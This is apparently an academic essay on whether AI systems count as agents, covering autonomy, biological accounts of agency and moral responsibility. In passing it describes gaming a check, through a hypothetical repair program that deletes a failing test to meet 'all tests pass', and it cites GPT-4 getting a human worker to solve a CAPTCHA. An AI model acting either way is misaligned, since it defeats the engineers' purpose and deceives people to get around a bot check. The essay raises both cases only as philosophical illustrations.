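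There is an obvious difference between this child reaching for the toy and somebody else moving her arm towards it. We have a concept of agency so that we can distinguish doing something from having something happen. A defender of a demanding definition could reply that the child is only on her way to being an agent, but if "agency" is reserved for reflective adults, we need another word for what she has.

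Habit supports the argument less well. Someone who drives home while thinking about dinner is not reflecting on her driving, but she could begin to at any moment, and would if a dog ran into the road. The example shows that people can act without reflecting at the time, but not that an agent could lack the ability to reflect altogether.

Habits are also a problem for the moderate definition. Pacherie describes experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then made the food unappetising or let the rats eat their fill, which is much the same change that the two lever systems faced. Goal-directed rats stopped pressing, but overtrained rats carried on, which suggests that the setting was triggering their response. Psychologists have since used the same procedure with people. The moderate definition seems to exclude such a response because it does not depend on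 any goal the animal has.

Pacherie warns that researchers use "habitual" both for a direct link between a stimulus and a response, which is not goal-directed, and for a choice based on stored values, which is, at least on the account she cites. That account makes it easier to count the habitual lever system as goal-directed than List's definition of a desire does. The drive home is more complicated than a lever press, because the driver represents her destination and the trip serves to get her there. If she absent-mindedly turns towards her office on a Saturday, the turn itself serves no goal she has that day, but she still made it. The moderate definition can most naturally include the turn as part of a larger action that meets the conditions, much as the standard conception includes alerting the burglar.

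"Compulsion" covers several different cases. A bank clerk who opens a safe at gunpoint can still reflect, and may weigh the money against her life. The threat changes whether anyone should blame her. But she needs an excuse, which suggests that she acted. If the robber had forced her limp finger onto a fingerprint scanner, she would have nothing to excuse. The clerk at gunpoint is also still a responsible agent, since people would blame her if she pocketed some of the cash. The example therefore separates acting from being to blame for an act, but leaves open whether an agent could lack the capacity for responsibility.

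Someone who keeps washing hands she knows are clean is a harder case. O'Brien suggests that people remain intentional agents during such behaviour because they still have capacities for flexibility that they are not exercising. Ferrero mentions being in the grip of a compulsion, along with sneezing, as difficult to classify as a doing or a happening.

Some brain injuries produce even more doubtful cases. Pacherie describes two conditions, both apparently due to damage in the middle part of the frontal cortex, in which nearby objects compel patients to act on them. Utilization behaviour follows extensive damage to both sides of the brain, while anarchic hand syndrome follows damage to one side and leaves the patient unable to control the opposite limb. The hand may grasp a cup competently, but if the patient's own goals play no part, it is hard to say that she picked up the cup. These patients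 are therefore poor evidence that people who are compelled to do something are still acting.

The argument would also be logically weak if each of its examples lacked only one feature, because agency without reflection and agency without responsibility could both be possible even if agency lacking both were not. The example of the infant avoids this problem, because infants have neither feature. But infants, drivers and bank clerks all have feelings and living bodies, so the human examples alone cannot show that a machine could act.

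### Whether subtraction removes something essential

O'Brien tentatively suggests that feeling may be the one condition of agency that cannot be dropped. A cat stalking a pigeon and a child reaching for an apple differ greatly in what they can think, but there is something it is like to be each of them. The pigeon excites the cat and the apple looks delicious to the child, and these experiences help to cause and guide what they do. Adult deliberation also often starts with something striking us as attractive or disgusting. O'Brien adds that we may understand why a hungry animal lunges for food partly because we know what hunger is like. She therefore considers making a first-person perspective a condition of intentional agency, which would also give some unity to a very varied category.

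She admits that this condition is open to challenge. We can explain beliefs and desires by what they do, without mentioning how they feel, which would allow for agents that feel nothing. Her point about understanding also seems to be more about us than about the agents. The cat would still be an agent even if its behaviour baffled a person who had never been hungry. Her point about guidance is stronger, because feelings do seem to help produce behaviour in animals. But that leaves open whether something other than feeling could do the same in a machine. Some philosophers also hold that there are no beliefs without consciousness, which would exclude unfeeling machines for a different reason.

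Others, including Barandiaran, think a living body is essential to agency. Facal reports that at the Montreal symposium, Barandiaran suggested describing current AI systems as intelligence without agency because, unlike organisms, they do not maintain themselves or have outcomes that matter to them. On this view, the robot cook has nothing at stake in following a recipe, because a ruined soup does it no harm.

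Ferrero discusses a family of views that model agents on self-maintaining organisms, and raises a difficulty about immortal beings. A woman who became indestructible and no longer needed food could still get up, argue with her neighbours and plant tulips. It would be strange to say that she had stopped acting, so the threat of death can't be essential to action. Outcomes would still matter to her, as a defender of the biological view might point out, but they would now matter because of what she wants and cares about. Wanting is much closer to the moderate definition's condition about goals than to metabolism.

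A more radical objection is that subtraction misdescribes how human capacities fit together. Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, criticises the idea that we can explain perception and desire without mentioning reason, and then add rational reflection as a separate capacity that monitors and regulates them. He thinks this idea faces versions of two problems for Descartes's division between mind and body. First, if perception and desire are intrinsically independent of reason, it is unclear how reason could interact with them in the right way. Second, it is unclear why a person who merely oversees an animal's desires would be entitled to think of that animal as "I" rather than "it". Boyle prefers a "transformative" view, on which reason changes what perceiving and desiring are. If so, taking reflection away from an adult would not leave an infant's agency.

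The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action reports a parallel dispute about Wittgenstein's question of what is left of raising an arm when we subtract the arm's going up. The usual reading assumes that an action is a movement plus a further ingredient, but several philosophers think the search for this ingredient is bound to fail. Someone could agree with them and still think that infants act.

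Boyle's objection does less damage to the moderate definition than it first seems to. He holds, as quoted in *The Intellectual Animal* (2019), that the perceptions and desires of rational animals differ in species from those of other animals but are "certainly the same in genus". A general definition of agency needs only a common genus. *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argues against even the difference in species, at least for perception, on the grounds that if other animals do not perceive in precisely the sense that we do, they do not perceive at all. Boyle does give us a reason to state the subtraction argument more carefully. We should ask what an infant and an adult have in common, without assuming that the adult is an infant with something added.

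### Whether the human model distorts the subject

Pacherie (2026) objects in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to treat human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it difficult to give positive accounts of more elementary forms of agency. For instance, if we describe an infant's reach for a toy by subtracting features from that paradigm, we can say that she reaches without deliberating or justifying herself, but not what guides her hand.

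Research on joint action shows how this can go wrong. Some philosophers explained activities such as dancing the tango through elaborate connections between the partners' intentions, which require each partner to understand the other's mind well. As Pacherie's encyclopedia entry recounts, critics objected that young children and other animals act together without such sophisticated abilities. Minimalists now explain at least some joint actions by a more modest ability to track what a partner is doing and adjust one's own behaviour towards a common goal. They drew on experiments on how people coordinate in real time, which the earlier philosophers had said little about.

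The moderate definition is only partly open to Pacherie's criticism. Its conditions are positive, and it does not require representations to take the form of sentences. It can therefore accept the proposal she describes, that some goals have motor, perceptual or map-like formats. But its concepts of "representation" and "goal" are clearly weakened versions of the concepts of human belief and desire. A biologist who started with bacteria would probably have chosen different conditions.

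Other philosophical traditions raise doubts about which human actions to start from. The Stanford entry on action mentions Japanese and Buddhist discussions of action without a self. These discussions count against definitions that require self-government more than against the moderate one, which does not mention a self. The Chinese idea of *wuwei*, or "nonaction", is harder to reconcile with the moderate definition. On one reading of the *Daode Jing*, *wuwei* is an ideal way of acting that is neither involuntary nor goal-oriented, so some of the best human actions would lack the goal-orientation that the moderate definition requires of every action.

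Butcher Ding in the *Zhuangzi* is the classic example of someone in such harmony with his work that he no longer needs to think about it or make an effort. If the story describes a very high level of skill, as some interpreters think, Ding presents no problem for the moderate definition. He isn't thinking about his goal, but he would surely notice if somebody replaced the ox with a table. On a more radical reading, the text contrasts the Way with skill, and it is doubtful that representations and goals could capture what he is doing. Anyone who accepts that reading has a real objection to the definition.

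According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, anthropologists have always been wary of reducing agency to Western notions of personal choice and autonomy, because societies differ over who can exercise it and how much they value it. Some anthropologists write about the agency of spirits or works of art. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle contest the assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual. This variation is good evidence against defining agency by one society's ideal of a person, but weaker evidence about whether a particular machine has goals, since people can treat a statue as an agent regardless of what is inside it.

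Even ordinary judgements about who acted intentionally may be less neutral than they look. Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, argues that the concept of intentional action serves to focus our evaluative concern. This would help explain the Knobe effect, the finding that people more readily call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good. If Kelley is right, our reactions to examples partly reflect what we want to praise or criticise, so an interest in responsibility already influences them. This makes them an unreliable guide to whether agency requires responsibility.

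Participants in the Montreal symposium discussed whether human agency should be the benchmark for other systems. Some asked whether accounts centred on reflective self-awareness capture anything universal, or only how one culture understood personhood in one period. Several wanted to examine each form of agency on its own terms instead of measuring it against an idealised human. Jeff Sebo separately cautioned against applying stricter standards to AI than to humans.

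The usual reply is that a paradigm is a starting point, not a standard other cases must match. Schools teach whole numbers before fractions, but fractions are no less numbers for being taught later. Similarly, philosophers can learn from human beings that agents represent their surroundings and pursue goals, then apply those conditions to a robot without asking how closely it resembles a human.

How well this reply works depends on the role human beings play as the paradigm. It is entirely convincing if they serve as a test. It also works if human agency is explained first, as long as the resulting conditions do not mention human beings. It fails if they are a prototype, because a system then counts as an agent by resembling them. If they are a sample, the robot does not have to look or behave like a person, but it must share whatever nature turns out to underlie human action. The moderate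 definition states conditions that a system either meets or doesn't, so its defenders can use human beings as a test and a source of ideas, and need not treat them as a prototype or a sample.

The example a theory starts from can still affect its conclusions. Starting with an adult reaching for a glass of water draws attention to beliefs and desires, while starting with an organism keeping itself alive draws attention to self-maintenance. Ferrero thinks each approach has a weakness. Views that start from life may count too many simple organisms as agents and have trouble accounting for the rational side of human agency. Views that start from psychology can easily accommodate machines with a sufficiently complex psychology. That ease results partly from their starting point, so it should carry little weight as evidence that machines are agents.

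## Agency without autonomy

Views of agency that start from life and views that start from psychology often disagree about autonomy. Critics say that machines are not agents because they are not autonomous, while engineers call the same machines autonomous agents. Both can be right, because "autonomy" has at least five senses. The moderate definition requires a little autonomy in one of these senses and none in the other four.

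### Five senses of "autonomy"

In its weakest sense, autonomy is operational independence, which means running without step-by-step human intervention. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, contrast a driverless car, which can navigate different routes, with a remote-controlled car, which needs constant human input. The moderate definition requires some operational independence, because a system's own representations and goals must produce its behaviour. A toy car that a child steers around a chair doesn't qualify, because the child sees the chair and wants to avoid it. But a system can have very little independence and still qualify. A code-repairing program that asks permission before every edit still works out each edit from its own description of the bug. Independence isn't enough for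 agency either, since a dishwasher runs without help but isn't an agent.

Russell and Norvig's textbook uses "autonomous" in another sense, in which a system is autonomous to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned rather than on what its designer knew. Longin draws a similar line between systems with hand-written rules and systems that learn from data. The moderate definition does not depend on this difference. The robot that sets objects upright has to register that a bottle has fallen, but its engineers could have written every rule it follows, and it need never get better at lifting bottles. The habitual lever system learned all its values from experience, yet it is a more doubtful agent than a system whose model an engineer wrote by hand.

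Many people use "autonomy" to mean the ability to choose one's own ends. Formosa and colleagues require an autonomous agent to generate, modify and prioritise its goals. They also require it to have an adequate range of worthwhile options, a condition they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. Drinking the water is still something he does, even though he isn't directing his life in any meaningful way. The moderate definition requires a system to have goals, but not to have chosen them itself.

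Frankfurt and Bratman were interested in self-government through reflection. Frankfurt cared most about the second-order desires he called volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and doesn't want the craving to move him, while the other doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt called anyone who doesn't care in this way a "wanton", and he thought that very young children and all other animals are wantons too. He allowed that a wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants. A wanton who wants the drug, knows where his dealer lives, and walks there because of that desire and knowledge fully meets the moderate definition of agency.

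A difficulty for Frankfurt is that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the whole person's standpoint. Bratman's self-governing policies offer a possible answer. Someone might adopt a policy of giving his wish for revenge no weight when he decides how to treat a colleague. Because the policy lasts for years and connects his thoughts and actions over that time, there is more reason to think it represents his standpoint than to think a passing desire does. This is a plausible account of self-government, but people do many things that no such policy covers, such as picking an apple over a pear.

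A programmer could also easily copy the bare structure in a machine, for example by giving the repair program a rule to ignore the goal of finishing quickly whenever it conflicts with passing the tests. The rule would control how much weight the goal of speed gets, but hardly anyone would call the program self-governing because of it. Self-government must therefore involve something besides one internal state's control over another.

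Finally, some philosophers use "autonomy" for the way a living thing keeps itself in existence. This use goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela and their idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. *I Act Therefore I Live* (Tomczyk 2024) describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that continually produce the network's own components. A cell does this, unlike the robot on the table. The moderate definition doesn't mention self-maintenance, but it would indirectly require it if, as defenders of the biological account believe, a system could not have goals of its own without maintaining itself.

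### Goals that somebody else assigned

At the Montreal symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that machines are not agents because they do not choose their own ends. He discussed the episode in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out of websites. As Facal reports, he accepted that such systems interact with and adapt to their surroundings, but argued that sophisticated behaviour does not make up for having goals that someone else assigned.

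Marion Korosec-Serfaty reached a similar conclusion through Aristotle's distinction between *physis* (nature) and *techne* (craft). Natural beings have a source of purpose within them, whereas artefacts get theirs from somebody else. An oak grows towards its mature form by itself, while a saw cuts planks because carpenters want planks. Korosec-Serfaty thinks current AI systems are closer to the saw, and that observing their performance or examining their internal workings would not be enough to show otherwise.

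Formosa and colleagues apply the objection even to what they call basic agency, the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They attribute basic agency to a bacterium but deny it to current AI systems, because designers specify in advance the outcomes those systems optimise. They conclude that the goal-directedness of AI is "more apparent than real".

The bacterium is an awkward example for this argument. Natural selection gave it the tendency to seek food, and it cannot revise that tendency, just as a program cannot refuse its assigned task. If agents have to choose their ends, the bacterium is not an agent. Formosa and colleagues write of "self-defined objectives", but for a bacterium this can only mean that its objective, survival, is good for the bacterium itself. Requiring that an objective be good for the agent is different from requiring that the agent choose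 it, and needs support from the biological account.

Humans do not choose their ends from nothing either. Hunger and fear come from biology, and a taste for chess or a sense of duty to one's parents comes largely from upbringing. Jeff Sebo relies on this point when he warns against holding AI to stricter standards than humans. He distinguishes minimal, intentional and rational agency. Intentional agency involves beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the capacity to revise one's beliefs and desires in light of reasons, so only a rational agent could question the ends it started with.

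One possible objection is that adults, unlike programs, question the goals they were given. A man brought up to take over the family shop may become a nurse instead. That choice is a good reason to call him autonomous, but he was already an agent when he stacked shelves in the shop as a boy.

Formosa and colleagues unintentionally provide a stronger example. They compare current AI systems to people formed by oppressive socialisation, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. Some theorists of autonomy deny that a woman raised to defer to her husband in everything is fully autonomous, even if she endorses her deference on reflection, but nobody denies that she acts when she cooks meals or writes letters. The comparison supports Formosa and colleagues' conclusion that AI systems lack autonomy, but it undermines their claim that imposed goals also rule out basic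 agency.

These comparisons do not show that a machine's goals are more than its designer's goals acting through the machine. To show that, we need to separate a goal's origin from its current role. Suppose an engineer wants code that works and gives a repair program the target "all tests pass". The program finds that deleting the failing test would meet this target, so it deletes the test. The deletion defeats the engineer's purpose, so that purpose cannot explain it, but the target stored in the program explains it well. Nothing in a saw, by contrast, explains which plank it cuts, so we have to look to the carpenter's goals.

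The saw and the program also differ when purposes change. If the carpenter decides to make chairs instead of tables, the saw cuts chair legs as soon as he picks it up. If the engineer loses interest in the bug, the program keeps trying to fix it until somebody stops it or changes its target. An assigned goal can therefore meet the moderate definition if it exists in the system and guides what the system does. Cossette-Lefebvre also worries that calling such systems agents will confuse people about trust and responsibility. He may be right, and that is a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that the systems aren't acting.

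### Whether every agent has some autonomy

Not everyone accepts that an agent could lack all the stronger kinds of autonomy. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil 2024), every agent has an autonomy of its own kind, because agents are systems that things can be *up to*. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair. It is not up to a Mars rover whether or how it explores.

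They use "autonomy" to mean what they call authenticity. An agent is authentic if what it does can be traced to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. A single-celled organism regulates itself but isn't authentic, because its response to light depends entirely on the kind of organism it is. Autonomy in this sense is different from self-regulation, from self-government, which they think only humans have among known agents, and from operational independence. A self-driving laboratory is an example of operational independence. It can generate hypotheses, design experiments for a robot to carry out, and use the results to form new hypotheses. They call it "self-driven", but say that people still prescribe what it does and how.

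In their model, three factors constantly influence an agent's actions and goals: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act) and its external environment. The agent's actions and goals change these factors in turn. For example, when a cat learns that falling glasses bring its owner running, that becomes part of its history and may give it a new reason to go to the table. The model doesn't require life or consciousness, so it allows for artificial agents. In 2024 they judged that language models were not yet agents, but thought that a suitable architecture built around one might be.

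This condition is stricter than any in the moderate definition. A robot that lifts its first bottle on the day it leaves the factory has almost no individual history. It is already an agent by the moderate definition, but if authenticity requires a formative past, the robot would not yet be authentic.

Individual history also may not distinguish the systems in the way van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want. The self-driving laboratory has a history in their sense, since each of its experiments depends on the results of earlier ones. They exclude it because humans prescribe its task, which repeats the objection from assigned goals. They also borrow a definition of authentic actions as those free from manipulative or distorting outside influences, which can conflict with their own definition. A dog that a cruel owner has trained to attack strangers does so because of its individual experience, but also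 because of manipulation. Their account makes more sense as a description of richer agents than as a minimum requirement for agency.

### The biological account

The biological account is more exact about what it would mean for a goal to be a system's own. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviewed definitions from robotics, computer science and biology, and found that they share a core idea, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. The paper argued that each part of this description sets a condition that is harder to meet than it looks.

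The individuality condition requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. An observer can treat a table, a lamp and a computer as one "workplace", but nothing about the objects themselves makes them a unit. Proponents of the condition note that robots usually get their identity in a similar way, because someone bolted the parts together or finds the whole useful. They think this cannot be enough. If a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, the observer must be an individual too, and if that takes another observer, the explanation never ends.

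The interactional asymmetry condition requires the system to be an active source of its exchanges with the environment. It is tempting to measure this by energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence fare no better. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry in terms of modulation, which they write as

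$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they interact. The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetrical, since how each state changes depends on both. The asymmetry comes from $p$, which stands for some of the conditions in $Q$. During a period $T$, the system's own state changes $p$. For instance, when the diver pushes off with her legs, a change in her muscles replaces solid ground with free fall. The environment does not usually alter the conditions in this way. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeler often has to decide what counts as a condition and what as a variable.

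The normativity condition requires the system to regulate its exchanges according to norms that it generates or makes its own, and that it can fail to meet. A planet does not meet this condition because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they do not serve any norm of hers, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a norm that arises from the kitten's own body, but the kitten is not the source of the warming.

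Barandiaran and colleagues trace all three conditions to a single kind of organisation. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated. The network adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Tomczyk asks why the flame is not an agent. One answer is that a flame does nothing to counteract a draught, and so lacks what Ezequiel Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the ability to improve one's situation when conditions become unfavourable.

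Their examples do not favour the biological account over the moderate definition. On both accounts, the tremors and the kitten's warming are not actions, because although the patient and the kitten have goals, those goals do not produce the tremors or the warming. Both also imply that a gas in a container is not an agent, and that a cell is not acting when water simply passes through its membrane. The accounts differ on the bacterium that swims towards sugar, but few people have firm intuitions about whether bacteria act.

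On Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. People sometimes take the biological account to show that only living things are agents, because an agent needs norms of its own, only something that has to keep itself in existence has such norms, and only living things have to do this. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the last premise, since the self-sustaining network could consist of habits or patterns of brain activity instead of chemical reactions. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that maintains its own identity. Someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because that identity depends on it, even though his survival doesn't. Tomczyk expects that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever builds one, will be functionally indistinguishable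 from an organism without being biologically alive.

### A bacterium, a robot vacuum cleaner and a language-model agent

The bacterium meets all three conditions easily. Its metabolism produces the parts that carry out the metabolism and the membrane that encloses them. Because of how it is built, sugar is good for it and certain other compounds are poisonous. It changes the way its flagella (whip-like tails) rotate as the concentration of sugar rises or falls, so it tends to end up where there is more sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it registers only these rises and falls, not its own movement through space. This is a further reason to doubt that it also meets the moderate definition.

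A robot vacuum cleaner fails the individuality condition. A casing holds its parts together, but the parts do not produce or repair one another. A factory made them, and the owner replaces the worn brushes. The vacuum cleaner comes closer to meeting the interactional asymmetry condition. When it turns away from a staircase or speeds up its brush on a carpet, its own state changes the conditions under which it and the floor interact. But Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a prerequisite for the other conditions. They also require the system as a whole to do the regulating, not a subsystem that acts as a central controller, and the navigation software could fairly be described as such a subsystem.

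Under the normativity condition, a machine that misses a corner has failed by its owner's standards, but nothing bad happens to it. Recharging is harder to dismiss. Many models drive back to a dock when the battery runs low, so movement maintains the charge that makes movement possible. Neither would last long without the other, which comes surprisingly close to the definition of a self-sustaining network. A defender of the biological account can reply that running out of power does the machine little harm. It can sit for a year with a flat battery and start again when someone charges it, whereas a bacterium that goes without energy for long enough falls apart. This difference is real, but it concerns what happens after the machine stops, and it is not obvious why that should affect whether the machine is doing anything while it cleans.

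Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency*. They find it hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text in process, the network that transforms it, or the hardware underneath, but none of these maintains itself. Developers supply the norms from outside, through the error function used in training. The bare model starts nothing by itself and only responds to prompts.

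Barandiaran and Almendros concede more about interactional asymmetry once engineers add memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools or other agents to a language model. They compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain lost agency. A language-model system that writes a plan and reads it before its next step likewise changes the conditions under which it will respond. They think such a system can partly escape its reactive nature this way, but still isn't an agent because it lacks individuality and norms of its own.

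One of their arguments about norms does not apply well to systems with tools. They say that language models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them to look for it. But a code-repairing program can read a failed test result and revise its edit without the user asking it to. This example does not undermine their more important argument, because the program's existence is not at risk however many times the test fails.

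Barandiaran and Almendros also grant that language models can "comfortably be characterized as agents" on a view that defines the mind by how it represents the world and draws inferences. The moderate definition is closely related to that view but also requires goals that guide behaviour. Their case against machine agency therefore rests largely on rejecting this way of defining agency, and only partly on what the machines can do.

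### Longin and Barandiaran on a system's own norms

Longin's claim that every AI system meets all three conditions conflicts with Barandiaran's view. Facal reports that Barandiaran denied at the Montreal symposium in May 2026 that current AI systems are agents. Clémence Bergerot, who used much the same conditions there, took a position between theirs.

Some of the disagreement comes from Longin's interpretation of the conditions. He says that AI systems are individuals partly because an observer can tell them apart from their environment, which is the kind of reasoning the regress argument was meant to rule out. He also says they meet the asymmetry condition because they use computational resources or are statistically significant causes of change. These are versions of the energy and statistical measures that Barandiaran and colleagues rejected using the examples of the bird and the diver.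 But correcting these mistakes would not end the dispute, because Longin could instead cite the example of the vacuum cleaner at the staircase, which does modulate its interaction with the floor.

Longin and Barandiaran disagree mainly about what makes a norm a system's own. Longin assumes that a norm is the system's own if people programmed the system to fulfil it. Barandiaran requires that the system's self-maintaining organisation make success and failure matter to it, so Barandiaran and colleagues do not accept a system that merely optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. They disagree about the condition of individuality for the same reason. Longin accepts a boundary drawn by engineers, while Barandiaran requires the system to produce its own.

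Longin's assumption is too weak. He counts the successful execution of a given internal function as a goal, and by that standard even a pocket calculator has goals.

Barandiaran and colleagues' premise is more demanding, but it does not require norms to originate inside the system. They accept that social norms come partly from outside, and that these become a person's own when she internalises them, acts according to them, and is affected by success or failure, for instance in her standing among other people. So even on the biological account, an assigned goal does not by itself disqualify a machine from being an agent, though current machines are disqualified because they have nothing at stake.

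This premise is appealing partly because it explains why failure exists in nature at all. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) holds that self-maintaining systems involve a distinctive form of causation, in which goals take the place of equilibria. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it makes no sense to ask whether it has succeeded. A cell has to keep working to stay away from equilibrium, or it dies. This is an attractive account of how the first norms arose, but it does not follow that every later norm must arise in the same way. A stored target that a program can miss also provides a standard of failure. The regress argument has a similar gap. If not every individual can depend on an observer, then some must distinguish themselves without one, but it does not follow that every agent must.

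We can test whether stakes are necessary for agency by varying them and keeping everything else fixed. Imagine two copies of a program that books trips. One pays for its server out of its fees and shuts down permanently if the money runs out, while a foundation pays for the other's server indefinitely. Only the self-financing copy has anything at stake. Both read the same timetables, compare the same fares and buy the same nine o'clock ticket to Lisbon because it gets the customer there by noon. It would be strange to say that only one of them bought the ticket.

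Barandiaran could reply that neither copy acts, because neither produces its own parts. But then the risk of shutdown, which was supposed to turn a mere target into the system's own norm, makes no difference to whether it is an agent. He may still be right that only self-maintaining systems have interests, so that things can go well or badly for them. The self-financing copy perhaps has the beginnings of an interest in selling tickets, but that does not explain why it chose the nine o'clock flight over the eleven o'clock one. Explaining that choice requires its representation of the timetable and its goal of getting the customer to Lisbon by noon, and the other copy has both.

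## Agency without responsibility

Suppose the trip-booking program buys a ticket for the wrong Saturday, and the customer misses her sister's wedding. If the moderate definition is correct, the program acted when it bought the ticket. But hardly anyone would say that the program should feel ashamed or that the customer should sue it. Facal notes that AI researchers often describe agents this way, without presupposing that they have experiences or are morally responsible in any robust sense. Some philosophers think this is confused or even dangerous. Most of their arguments concern moral agency, the capacity to act in ways that people can judge morally, but a few also challenge the claim that such programs are agents at all.

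### Four questions about a harm

Suppose a dog escapes from a garden and bites a postman. The dog caused the injury, and it is a proper target for correction or removal: its owner can train or muzzle it, and a court may order her to have it put down. Few people blame the dog, since it doesn't know that biting postmen is wrong. If anyone has to pay the postman, it will be the owner, who in some legal systems owes him damages even if she took every reasonable precaution.

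We can therefore ask who or what caused a harm, what needs correcting or removing, who is to blame, and who is legally liable. The answers can differ in other ways too. A woman who puts what she thinks is poison in her neighbour's tea is to blame for trying, even if it is sugar and harms nobody. A company can be liable for something an employee did against its instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry, moral responsibility requires capacities that are not identical with causal powers, so we cannot always infer that someone who caused an outcome is responsible for it.

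According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the concept of moral responsibility sometimes overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality. "Accountable" is the most confusing of these terms. Some philosophers call a system accountable if it is the source of some good or evil, which makes it a proper target for correction or removal. Others mean that it has to answer to other people for its conduct, which is much closer to being blameworthy. The dog is accountable only in the first, weaker sense.

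### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) used the weaker sense to argue that some artificial systems are moral agents. They define an agent as a system that responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability).

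Whether a system has these capacities depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of observable features used to describe it. *Moral agency without responsibility?* (Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a program that rates job applicants. Someone who sees only the résumés going in and the ratings coming out sees a system that responds to input, sorts applications by itself and learns from data. At that level the program is an agent, but someone who can also inspect the algorithm may see only a procedure.

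Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what we can observe. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if any of them violates it. For example, we might set the threshold at a gap of two points out of a hundred between a program's average ratings of equally qualified men and women. A gap of three points in a single batch would then make the program evil. This standard is harsh, but it requires no information about what the program thinks or feels. Floridi and Sanders call the result "mind-less morality".

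In their view, a moral agent of this kind is accountable for the harm it causes but not responsible for it, because responsibility requires the right intentional states. Fritz and colleagues report that the equivalent of punishment would be to modify the program, disconnect it from the network, or delete it. The view is partly meant to be fair to people. Nobody can fully foresee what a self-learning system will do, so an ethics that recognises only human moral agents may overburden the system's designers and users.

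The moderate definition implies less than this, because it does not classify any machine as a moral agent. It is also not just a weaker version of Floridi and Sanders's definition. A résumé program that turns text into ratings may well have no goal that guides what it does, and if so, it is not an agent by the moderate definition. The robot that stands bottles upright is an agent by that definition, but if it can never change its rules, it is not adaptable in Floridi and Sanders's sense.

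Their use of "moral agent" is also far from the usual one. Brey (2014) finds that existing definitions emphasise three features: moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, other people expect them to meet moral standards, and they are responsible for their actions and accountable for the consequences. The résumé program has no concept of right and wrong and bears no responsibility. People do expect it not to discriminate, but they also expect a set of scales to give customers fair weight. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) also criticises the theory for neglecting mental states.

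### Whether moral agents must be conscious

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, distinguishes agency from moral agency. A sophisticated computer that met the criteria for agency would be an artificial agent, but to be a moral agent it would also have to have duties and be accountable for its behaviour. Himma argues that the necessary conditions for moral agency presuppose consciousness, so machines can be moral agents only if they can be conscious.

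This argument does not affect the moderate definition if it concerns only conditions such as free choice and an understanding of moral rules. But a moral agent must also be an agent, and if being an agent requires consciousness too, then unconscious machines are not agents of any kind. Anyone who draws this conclusion needs to show that nothing can represent its surroundings or pursue a goal without experience. Facts about duty and blame don't support that claim, because it is about minds in general.

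Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether there could be a moral agent that feels nothing. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and insult people just as we do, but it would never feel guilt, sympathy or pain. Véliz thinks such a creature could certainly do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm, but that it could not be a moral agent. Her argument has roughly the following steps:

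1. Moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
4. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain, as far as anyone can tell.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain and doesn't know what she is complaining about. Similarly, Véliz says that when a robot offers to carry a person's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction.

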